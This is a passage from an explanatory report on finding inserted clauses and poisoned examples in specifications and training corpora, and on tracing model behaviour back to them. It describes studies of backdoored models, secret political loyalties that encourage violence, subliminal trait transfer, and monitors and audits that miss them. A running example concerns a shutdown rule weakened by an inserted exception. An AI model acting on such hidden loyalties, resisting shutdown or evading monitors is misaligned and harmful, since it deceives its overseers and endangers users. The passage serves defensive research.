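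Many of the false alarms came from Logion's bias toward common forms. For example, it replaced future tenses with present ones and feminine forms with masculine ones. Cowen-Breen and colleagues also note that if scribes replaced harder readings with easier ones, the scribes' version may be more probable than the original. A smoothly written interpolation could therefore score higher than the genuine text around it.

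Plausible errors also proved hard to detect in a larger set of real errors. For *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (Brooks, Haubold and colleagues, 2024), an expert spent more than 100 hours examining 1,000 suspicious words from Psellos. He reached a firm verdict on 763 and judged 217 of those to be errors. The researchers compared several detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct word. Guessing scores 0.5. The best detector scored 0.75 on digitisation errors, 0.71 on printing errors and only 0.59 on scribal errors.

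GPT-4 scored 0.57 on the whole set, but models have improved greatly since 2024 and a current one might do much better. The test was also severe, because most of its correct words were ones that an earlier version of Logion's score had flagged as suspicious. Still, the order makes sense. Brooks and colleagues observe that the errors that survive for centuries are the ones that make logical sense, and a careful interpolator tries to write insertions that make sense too.

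### Philo-L1 and Latin

A newer system for Latin, Ferrara's *Philo-L1* (May 2026), drops the restriction to similar-looking words. It treats correction as a kind of translation, taking a damaged sentence and generating a repaired one, so it can add, remove or reorder words. The model has about 297 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

Ferrara trained Philo-L1 on about 5 million pairs of sentences, one intact and one artificially damaged. The nine types of damage included confused letters, wrongly divided words, changes of order, skips from one word to an identical one further on, and accidental repetition. Philo-L1 restored the exact original in 74.01% of tests. In a direct comparison, it scored 77.96%, while Latin BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, scored 0.50%. Latin BERT can only fill a gap that somebody has marked, so the difference mainly shows that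 filling gaps is the wrong approach to this task.

Philo-L1 also scored 94.51 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Most words in a damaged sentence are still correct, so a program that left the sentence unchanged would also score fairly high.

Logion and Philo-L1 both learn to repair accidental damage to text. Such damage usually makes a sentence less grammatical or less sensible, and the models learn to undo that. The longer shutdown rule is grammatical and makes sense, so a model trained this way has nothing to repair. Developers could train a similar model on pairs of rules with and without an added, fluent exception. It might then learn to delete such exceptions, but specifications contain many genuine exceptions written in the same form, and it would probably delete many of those too.

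### Whether AI models notice altered text

Large language models can follow an argument, so they might detect a clause that is fluent but doesn't fit the argument around it. Two studies from 2026 tested a similar ability by altering text that a model had written and checking whether the model detected the change.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models could detect changes to their own chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The researchers gave the models their working on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, with half of the examples altered. The models did no better than chance (50%) when they were told nothing about possible changes, and usually only slightly better than chance when they were told that somebody might have changed the text. On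 two of the three sets of questions, most results were not clearly above chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the working.

The models were best at detecting insertions, but only obvious ones. In one test, the researchers told them that somebody had changed one step and asked them which one. When the change was an added sentence about the Amazon rainforest in the middle of an unrelated problem, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of general knowledge questions. They found a deleted or reworded step in only a few per cent of questions.

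In a variation, the models had to finish the working before reporting whether anyone had changed it. This time the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the steps around it, and accuracy fell well below 50%. An interpolated clause is much more like this sentence than like the one about the rainforest.

The successful detections relied on some of the same signs that philologists use. One model detected that the working discussed options A to G and then I, but not H. Another identified that the answer options had the wrong letters in the working. In a third case, the sign was a difference in style, as one step began "Option D suggests" where the others used "This means". Napa and colleagues selected these successes as illustrations, and the overall rates show that some of them were rare.

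The second study, *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), changed the text while the model was still writing. It gave 19 open models 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. The study tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word.

Cetoli measured the surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement and compared it with the average for an untouched answer to the same question. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The largest rise corresponds to a perplexity about 1.7 times as high. The comparison is rough because the answers diverged from the untouched ones after the first replacement, so the later tokens belonged to a different text.

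Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of written replies remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. Much more often, the answer became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. When asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. When models did explain the odd word, they usually called it a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

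The models whose surprisal rose most did not comment on the odd word most often. Surprisal rose by 0.54 nats for gpt-oss-20B, which mentioned the word in 13% of replies, and by 0.18 nats for Qwen2.5-14B, which did so in 46%. A lack of comment is therefore weak evidence that the word did not affect a model's predictions.

### Using a model to review a document

Asking a model to review a specification differs from both groups' experiments. The model did not write the text, reads it as input, and usually has no correct answer to check it against. The closest comparison is another test by Napa and colleagues, in which models examined other models' working and did about as well as on their own. This suggests that they were looking for general oddities rather than recognising their own style, so the weak results may well apply to documents too.

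Both studies left out the strongest commercial models. Napa and colleagues could not test them because the developers don't let users insert words into the model's reasoning, and Cetoli used only models that fit on one graphics card. A reviewer can give a leading model any document as input, so neither study shows the most that such a model could find.

The wording of the request probably matters a good deal. A reviewer who asks only for a summary should not expect the model to point out that a clause looks inserted. Cetoli cites research showing that models lean towards answering yes to direct questions like "has anyone tampered with this?" It would be safer to ask the model to list places where a rule conflicts with its explanation, its examples or another section, because a person can check each conflict against the text. The model's account of how a clause got there should carry no weight,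 because the models in Cetoli's study readily invented innocent explanations.

If the investigator can see the model's probabilities, they may reveal more than its comments. Cetoli's idea of measuring the words after a change could also apply to documents, though none of these studies tried it. The investigator would remove a suspect clause and see whether the following text becomes more predictable. If "This rule has no exceptions" follows the shutdown rule, as in the earlier example, a model should assign that sentence a much higher probability once "without good reason" is removed.

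Old drafts with planted clauses could show how much weight a model's flags deserve, as they could for each philological sign. Suppose a model flags 60% of the planted clauses and 5% of the genuine ones. If one clause in 100 is an insertion, a flag raises the probability that a clause is an insertion from 1% to about 11%, and the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 0.4%.

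## Screening a training corpus for inserted examples

Nobody can read a billion documents, so a developer who wants to check a whole training corpus must first have software score every item. People then read only the items with the worst scores. Logion ranks the words of a single author in much the same way, but a training corpus is far larger and the insertions in it may be far rarer.

### The signs that screening software uses

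The simplest method compares word frequencies. If an attacker plants the same trigger or slogan in many examples, its words become more common than they should be. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, compared a suspect dataset with a reference dataset:

ratio(*w*) = *f*ₛ(*w*) / (*f*ᵣ(*w*) + 1/*n*)

Here *f*ₛ and *f*ᵣ are the word's shares of all words in the suspect and reference datasets, respectively, and *n* is the size of the reference dataset. Adding 1/*n* keeps the ratio finite when the reference dataset lacks the word. The software removes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the software would remove at most 5% of a clean dataset.

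Searching for rare words works best on a small dataset with a conspicuous trigger. In a web corpus, many harmless words, such as the names of new products, also appear in only a few hundred documents. The search misses insertions made up of common words. For example, none of the words in "without good reason" would look unusual in a specification.

Other methods look for outliers in a model's internal representations. A language model can convert each example into a long list of numbers, which software treats as a point in space. Examples with similar content get nearby points. Activation clustering divides the points into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspect. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the points vary most and flags those farthest along it. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the points at random and flags any that end up alone after only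 a few splits. These methods assume that most examples are clean and that the poisoned ones differ from the clean ones.

Inserted examples may not differ from the rest of the corpus in any way that screening can detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary training pairs, with 5,040 harmless ones and had anomaly detectors flag the most unusual 2%. Choosing 2% at random would have caught about two of the poisoned examples. Most of the configurations tested, which also included a language model as judge, caught none.

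Developers can also check an example's content against a source they trust. Alber and colleagues, who studied medical misinformation, built a knowledge-graph check for a trained model's answers, but a similar check could work on training text. Software would extract each claim and flag any missing from the graph. It would flag new discoveries along with falsehoods, and it would miss opinions, instructions and triggers because the graph contains only facts. Developers can check documents generated from a specification against the approved text. For example, a document in which the assistant resists shutdown for a good reason conflicts with the original rule against resisting shutdown, even if the document reads naturally.

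The most flexible method is a monitor, a language model that reads training examples and rates how suspicious each one is. A monitor can respond to the meaning of a whole conversation, but it may miss bad behaviour that looks like ordinary work. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), a Claude Haiku model read a 1% sample of training transcripts and raised 22 flags, one of them correct. The poisoned behaviour looked like legitimate tool use.

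### How many flags are right

When insertions are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the test is very good. Suppose that *b* of *N* items are bad, and that a test catches a share *r* of the bad items and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones. Then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(*N* − *b*))

A test that catches 90% of insertions and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean items would give these results:

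| Collection | Bad items caught | Clean items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 bad items in a billion documents | 225 | About 1,000,000 | About 0.02% |
| 250 bad items in 60,000 fine-tuning examples | 225 | About 60 | 79% |
| One bad sentence in a 1,000-sentence specification | 0.9 on average | About 1 | 47% |

In the billion-document corpus, reviewers would have to read about 4,400 flagged documents to find each bad one. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 4.4 million. In the specification, a reviewer would have about two sentences to check, so 47% precision would be adequate.

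Screening in stages reduces false flags. If a second test had the same error rates and made its errors independently of the first, it would cut the million false flags to about 1,000 and keep about 202 of the bad documents. Precision would rise to 17%. A third such test would leave about one false flag and 182 bad documents. But the tests will probably flag many of the same harmless documents, so the real improvement would be smaller. Each stage also misses some of the bad documents.

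### A hidden loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether poisoning is easier to detect in the training data or in the finished model's behaviour. They gave models a secret loyalty, meaning that the models covertly advanced the interests of a politician, whom the paper does not name. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. In other conversations it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

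Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 conversations. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met its conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not meet the conditions, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The researchers then ran black-box audits, in which an auditor can converse with a model but cannot see its weights or training data. They used five techniques:

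- asking the model about its loyalty
- writing the beginning of its answer
- writing the beginning of its private notes
- prompting it without the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

They also used Petri, an automated auditing agent, and varied how much the auditors knew.

Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected the loyalty 0% of the time with the five techniques at all three sizes, even when they knew what kind of user would set it off. Each 0% comes from 150 answers, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Petri's scores for the trained models were also hard to tell apart from those for untrained ones.

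When auditors knew the name, the five techniques did slightly better, revealing the loyalty in 4.7% of answers from the smallest model, 3.3% from the middle one and 6.0% from the largest. When they also knew the activating conditions, the rates were 4.7%, 13.3% and 16.7%. With the same knowledge, Petri triggered the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations, depending on the model. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor who had not tested an untrained model could easily have mistaken such answers for evidence of a loyalty.

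Lamerton and Roger then trained three more models with 7 billion parameters. They kept the amount of poisoned data roughly the same but added more ordinary conversations each time, so the poisoned share fell from 12.5% to 6.25% and then 3.125%. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the relevant tests.

To screen the data, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random transcripts from each mixture and rate how concerning each was as training data, from 1 to 5. The prompt did not mention politics or loyalty. The table counts a rating of 5 as a flag and adds rough estimates of recall, which Lamerton and Roger do not report:

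| Poisoned share | Correct flags | Precision, with 95% range | Poisoned transcripts expected in 100 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 | 71% (36–92%) | 12.5 | 40% |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 | 60% (23–88%) | 6.25 | 48% |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 | 33% (6–79%) | 3.125 | 32% |

These counts are so small that one flag more or less would change every percentage considerably. The recall estimates also assume that each sample contained the average number of poisoned transcripts. It is unclear from the paper whether the poisoned share includes conversations in which the model properly refuses a similar request. If it does, the monitor had fewer harmful conversations to find, and its recall was higher than estimated.

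The monitor raised two false flags in each sample, or about 2% of the clean transcripts. This suggests that its precision fell because there were fewer poisoned transcripts to find, not because dilution made them harder to recognise. Across the three samples, the monitor caught about 41% of the poisoned transcripts and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones. At those rates, screening a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, would produce about 100 correct flags and 22 million false ones.

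Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable, provided somebody reads it, because the monitor would also flag about two transcripts in every hundred from a clean dataset. Once an investigator has confirmed one bad example, it can guide a search for others with the same source or subject. The chance that a sample of *n* transcripts yields at least one correct flag is:

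P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *sr*)ⁿ

If the poisoned share *s* is 3.125% and the recall *r* is 41%, a monitor reading 100 transcripts would miss the poison entirely about 27% of the time. Reading about 230 would reduce that to 5%. If only 250 of 60,000 examples were poisoned, the monitor would have to read about 1,750 to reach the same 5%, and people would have to dismiss about 38 false flags.

Complicated behaviours may be easier to find in the data because they take more examples to teach. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor that made a model profess love for the politician after a fixed phrase. The backdoor worked every time after about 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full training set.

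### Phantom Transfer

A monitor will struggle to detect an inserted example if the text shows no sign of what it teaches. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original demonstration, in which a model acquired a preference for owls from sequences of numbers. The effect was weak or absent when the two models had different base models.

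Draganov and colleagues produced a similar effect with ordinary-looking text, and it transferred between unrelated models. Their examples are short answers to everyday requests, such as a temperature conversion or a one-line definition. Models trained on them came to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, depending on the dataset. When asked for a favourite country, leader or religion, the models named the target in 51% of answers on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data.

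The researchers tried 11 defences. For two of them, word frequencies and a language-model judge, they tested an ordinary version and an informed one. The informed word filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and the informed judge received a description of the attack and its target. The averages below cover four models and four targets:

| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Answers naming the target after training |
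|---|---|---|
| Random deletion, for comparison | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequencies | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Language-model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | None | 36% |

The ordinary word filter also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, and the ordinary judge flagged 7.8%, so a flag from either was practically no evidence of poison. Paraphrasing helped most, but the models still named the target in 8% to 70% of answers, depending on the model and target.

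Draganov and colleagues tried the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. After four clustering and outlier methods had filtered the data, the model still named the target in 30% to 82% of answers. This was an unusually hard test for those methods, because every example in the dataset was poisoned, so they had no clean majority to compare examples with. The fifth defence was a classifier trained on examples of the actual attack, which a real defender would not have. It removed the preference for Stalin, but the other three targets still appeared in 34% to 56% of answers.

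Phantom Transfer's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A few hundred poisoned examples scattered through a huge corpus would therefore probably have little effect. By contrast, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the dataset. Phantom Transfer is a greater worry when a fine-tuning set comes largely from one source. Adding clean data can weaken the effect, but the developer needs a lot of it and has to be able to trust it.

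Later audits detected the Reagan preference only some of the time. Petri scored most models that had the preference close to a clean model. Direct questions worked better: a GPT-5 judge, acting as an auditor, read the answers and suspected something in every assessment of the four poisoned models, compared with 30% for the clean one. However, its explanations mentioned Reagan in only 40% of assessments for one poisoned model, 30% for another and none for the other two.

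The researchers also made a version in which mentioning Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. Direct questions aroused suspicion in 0%, 10%, 20% or 80% of assessments, depending on the model, compared with 10% for the clean model. The judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism in its explanations.

### Why the two results are compatible

The poisoned conversations that Lamerton and Roger used show an assistant encouraging political violence, so a monitor can recognise them as bad training data without knowing about the attack. An inserted example of a correct temperature conversion, however, contains nothing objectionable, even if the monitor has been told about the attack. Lamerton and Roger warn that subliminal methods might evade dataset monitoring entirely.

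The same kinds of filter that failed on Phantom Transfer worked on most of the readable poison that Draganov and colleagues used as a check:

| Poisoned data | Caught by word frequencies | Caught by a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with the trigger word "BadMagick" | 100% | 100% |
| Examples that teach a Hitler persona (informed filters) | 100% | 100% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes (informed filters) | 0% | 100% |
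| Answers encoded as flower names (informed judge) | Not tested | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer (informed filters) | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The judge caught every encoded answer because the researchers had given it the key to the code. A real investigator would rarely have the key, and without it a flower name looks harmless. A monitor with only general instructions may therefore miss many readable poisoned examples. For instance, it might not flag a polite conversation in which an assistant delays a shutdown for a good reason. A monitor that was also given the approved rule would be much more likely to detect that the conversation conflicts with it.

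In subliminal learning, the meaning of the text may hardly matter. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models learned preferences from faithful paraphrases. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Even a careful check by a monitor, a human reviewer or a fact-checker can therefore rule out only insertions whose content the checker would have recognised as wrong.

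### Screening without relying on the meaning

Text that looks innocent to every reader may still contain a statistical pattern. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, studied answers from a model with a hidden instruction to wish the user harm while acting helpfully. Filters had already removed any answers that looked suspicious. Amram then had a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, calculate the probability of each answer after two different descriptions of the assistant:

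Λ = log *p*(answer | secretly harmful assistant) − log *p*(answer | ordinary assistant)

A positive value is evidence for the harmful description. One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added the values for 30 answers. The totals separated the harmful model's answers from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Asking GPT-4.1 to choose between the two descriptions gave 0.48, about the same as guessing.

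Amram's method needs specific suspicions to test. Given 30 answers and six possible instructions, it identified the right instruction 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The 30 answers all came from one source, so a developer might use the method to check a batch from a single supplier, but it would help much less in finding 30 bad examples scattered among a million good ones.

Egan and colleagues look for traits that nobody has thought to test for. They take several datasets that one suspect model generated for different tasks, and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. They then compare how the weights changed. Different tasks should teach different skills, but a trait of the suspect model should change the weights in much the same way every time. For any direction *v* in the space of possible weight changes, they calculate:

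inconsistency(*v*) = variance of the change along *v* / (average change along *v*)²

A low value points to something that all the datasets taught. When the researchers amplified the change along the direction they had found, the model began to mention the trait in answers to unrelated questions. This approach suits a collection that is poisoned throughout, where a search for outliers fails. But the calculation produces a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. The published tests covered only preferences for animals.

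Training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, also doesn't depend on what the text seems to mean. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested it on animal preferences in three models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* The results were inconsistent. In one model, it picked out the examples responsible for a preference for dogs fairly well, but did less well with elephants. Removing individual tokens from training generally worked better than removing whole examples, possibly because only a small fraction of the tokens caused the effect.

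Researchers disagree about how widespread subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, while Egan and colleagues consider it a general phenomenon. Some forms are easier to detect than others. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.99 for detecting traits carried by the part of a model that handles its vocabulary, but conditional behaviours carried elsewhere remained a risk.

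Records of where the data came from avoid much of this difficulty. If a developer knows which model generated each example, it can test that model for unwanted traits, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests. If the model has one, the developer can discard all of that model's examples without working out which ones carry the trait.

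## Tracing a model's behaviour back to the text that caused it

Screening software has to look for every kind of bad example at once, but an investigator studying a model that has already misbehaved can work back from a particular prompt and answer. If the training corpus is still available, the investigator can search it for the words of the answer, estimate which examples contributed most, or retrain the model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Only retraining tests the cause directly, and it usually takes the most compute.

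### Searching the corpus for the model's words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. The tool works on the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes everything it trains them on. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

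The tool searches a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. It looks up a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens. The search ends next to the entries that share the longest opening with the phrase, so one lookup from each token of the answer is enough to find every long match.

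Most matches are stock phrases, so the tool keeps only those least likely to arise by chance. It estimates this by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens:

P(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose, with invented figures, that "without" makes up one token in 2,000, "good" one in 1,000 and "reason" one in 1,500. Even if the corpus's words were shuffled, "without good reason" would appear about once every 3 billion tokens, or about 1,500 times in total. Searching for the exception in the shutdown rule would therefore return far too many pages. Searching for an odd detail, such as the invented "Form 12", with a few words on either side might return only a handful.

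The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. In a test on 98 conversations, tracing an answer of about 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on average.

A match shows that the words are in the corpus, but it doesn't show that the model learned them there. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes. In Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty calls such matches "circumstantial evidence". His group looked for expressions that occur in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in Ai2's snapshot of the web. These expressions covered 43.2% of the text in the 100 top-earning self-published books on Amazon with substantial AI writing, and 37.6% in the 100 top-earning books with no detected AI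 writing. An investigator therefore needs to know how often ordinary text would match before treating a rare phrase as strong evidence.

Small changes in wording can make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OlmoTrace on code with renamed variables and found it ineffective for passages longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many files share.

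### A response that was never in the corpus

String search fails when the corpus never contained the words. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, both made of random tokens, without putting either in the training data. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset show that someone had trained a model on it.

The researchers imitated the effect that the secret would have had on the model's weights. A model's loss on a passage measures how badly it predicts that passage. The gradient of the loss, written ∇*L*, records how the loss would change with a small change to each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The researchers searched for token sequences that made this value as high as possible:

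cos(∇*L*(secret), ∇*L*(planted passage))

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, so that training on the planted passage moves the weights in the same direction as training on the secret would have.

The planted passages made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's top guesses, for example its 20 most likely. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of being in the top 20, and two random tokens have about a 1 in 6 million chance of both being there. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four secret responses of five tokens each, the probability of matching the model's score by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

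A search for the secret response would find nothing, even though the corpus contains the planted passages that caused it. Those passages are gibberish, however, and a standard quality filter rated every one of them low quality, so ordinary cleaning would probably have removed them. The fluent answers used in Phantom Transfer would be much more likely to survive cleaning, and they don't mention what the model learns from them either. A string search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the corpus didn't cause the behaviour.

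### Estimating each example's influence

Training data attribution doesn't need matching words. Its best-known method, the influence function, estimates how the model's loss on an output would change if the developer left out one example and retrained. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give this formula:

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*z* is a training example and *z*′ is the output under investigation. Without the middle term, the formula would multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the products. That sum is high when training on *z* moves the weights in a direction that also makes *z*′ more likely.

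The middle term is the inverse of *H*, the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the average loss over the whole training set. A single example can barely move the weights where the curvature is high, because the rest of the data constrains them, but an equally strong influence moves them much further where the curvature is low. The inverse accounts for this by shrinking the effect where curvature is high and enlarging it where curvature is low.

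Take an invented model with two weights, whose curvatures are 8 and 0.5. The bad output has the gradient (1, 1), example A has (4, 0) and example B has (0, 1):

Without curvature: A = 4, B = 1

With curvature: A = 4/8 = 0.5, B = 1/0.5 = 2

The correction reverses the ranking. A might be a sentence that reinforces ordinary grammar, as the entire corpus does, while B might be one of the few pages containing a particular false claim.

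For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. GradSim leaves it out, TrackStar estimates it from the gradients, and K-FAC breaks it into smaller matrices for each layer. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does.

To test whether the scores identify the right text, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. For each question, they checked whether the ten sentences scored as most influential were among those removed. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

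For the largest grammar model, the share of correct sentences in the top ten reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the share was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. A plain BM25 search scored 100% on reflexives, where the words alone identify the pattern, but did worse than the best attribution method in most other cases.

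Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two subjects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Short fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked too high, probably because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length.

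Those percentages come from comparing each example's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on an incorrect one. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", measuring influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. An investigator should also write down the answer the model ought to have given, and look for examples that push the model towards the bad answer rather than the correct one.

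### Finding planted examples

Sindlinger and colleagues looked for ordinary text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted bad examples in fine-tuning data and measured how many of the ten highest-ranked examples were among them. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LESS, in the table, is a cheaper approximation of an influence function, and RepT is the researchers' own method:

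| Method | Top ten correct, harmful examples | Top ten correct, backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classic influence function | 0.1–3.5% | 0.7–5.3% |
| LESS | 90.4–97.8% | 5.6–24.2% |
| RepT | 99.3–100% | 100% |

When the researchers looked at the classic method's top 250 results, still only about 5% were backdoor examples. A randomly ordered list would do as well if 5% of the examples were poisoned.

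RepT uses the model's internal states instead of its weights. For each example, it takes the internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient that shows how this state would have to change for the model to begin the response. It then ranks training examples by how closely these match those of the bad output. The planted backdoor examples share a trigger, so their internal states are probably similar, which suits this method. Insertions that make the same point in many different ways could be harder to find.

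A high score is also only an estimate of an example's effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the results of deleting or reweighting the examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports the claim they want to make. Investigators can guard against this by choosing their methods before they see the rankings and reporting the results of every method.

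### Removing data in groups

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced tracing by elimination. Their system starts from one wrong answer and treats the whole training set as suspect. Software sorts the examples into two clusters according to their estimated effect on the weights, then makes the model forget one cluster. It clears that cluster if:

*L*(attack, original model) ≥ *L*(attack, model without the cluster)

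*L* is the loss on the attacker's chosen answer, and it is lower when the model gives that answer more confidently. Removing harmless examples raises the proportion of poison, so the attack should be at least as strong as before, whereas removing poison should weaken it. The software divides the remaining suspect examples again and repeats the process until it cannot rule out any more.

Retraining at every step would take too long, so Shan and colleagues approximate it by training the original model further until it gives every possible answer equal probability on the forgotten examples, while keeping its performance on the rest.

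They tried this on nine combinations of attack and dataset in image recognition and malware detection, tracing 1,000 wrong answers for each. Precision was 98.4% to 99.8% and recall 96.8% to 99.9%. The average time per trace ranged from two minutes to three and a half hours, depending on the combination. An influence function scored below 69% on both measures for one of the simpler attacks. On a larger image collection, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

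The researchers attribute the influence function's poor results to the way poisoned documents work as a group. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed no more than 250 planted documents. If an attacker planted 500, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so a method that considers one document at a time could find none of them responsible. Even if an investigator found and removed 250, the backdoor would survive, because the other 250 are enough. Removed documents may therefore have contributed to the behaviour even if it continues without them.

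Shan and colleagues' standard backdoor tests also used far more than a small insertion, since poison made up a tenth of the training data. Their method did much worse in a later test on language models, with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones.

### Retraining as proof

A developer who has kept the training data, code and settings can sometimes test whether a suspect text caused a model's misbehaviour by removing the text and retraining the model. If the misbehaviour disappears and nothing else has changed, the text was a cause.

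To test the exception in the shutdown rule while keeping everything else the same, the developer should restore the twelve-word version, regenerate the training documents and retrain. Deleting the whole rule would remove the original instruction too. Broad deletion can also have side effects. Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing sentences about Warsaw could help a model name Prague as the Czech capital, because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

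Because results can vary widely with the random seed, as they did in the *SilentCall* experiments, one run with the text and one without it prove little. Suppose a developer trains three models with the suspect text and three without, and the behaviour appears in exactly the first three. If the text made no difference, the three bad models could equally well have been any three of the six:

P(perfect split by chance) = 1/20 = 5%

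With five models of each kind, the probability falls to 1 in 252.

As another control, a developer can remove the same number of randomly chosen documents. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical patterns, in which removing the most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing the suspect text tests whether the behaviour depends on it. To test whether the text is enough to produce the behaviour, the developer can add it to a clean corpus.

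The main obstacle to checking attributions by retraining is the amount of computation it takes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, reports that its checks took about 5,700 hours of graphics-card time. Repeating the pretraining of a leading commercial model several times would rarely be practical. If the suspect text entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat just that stage. If it entered late in pretraining, the developer can restart from a copy of the model saved before that point, provided the order of the documents was recorded. Testing on a smaller model takes even less computation, but the amount of poisoned text needed varies between models, so a negative result would not show that the text had no effect on the original model.

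### Systems that look up documents before answering

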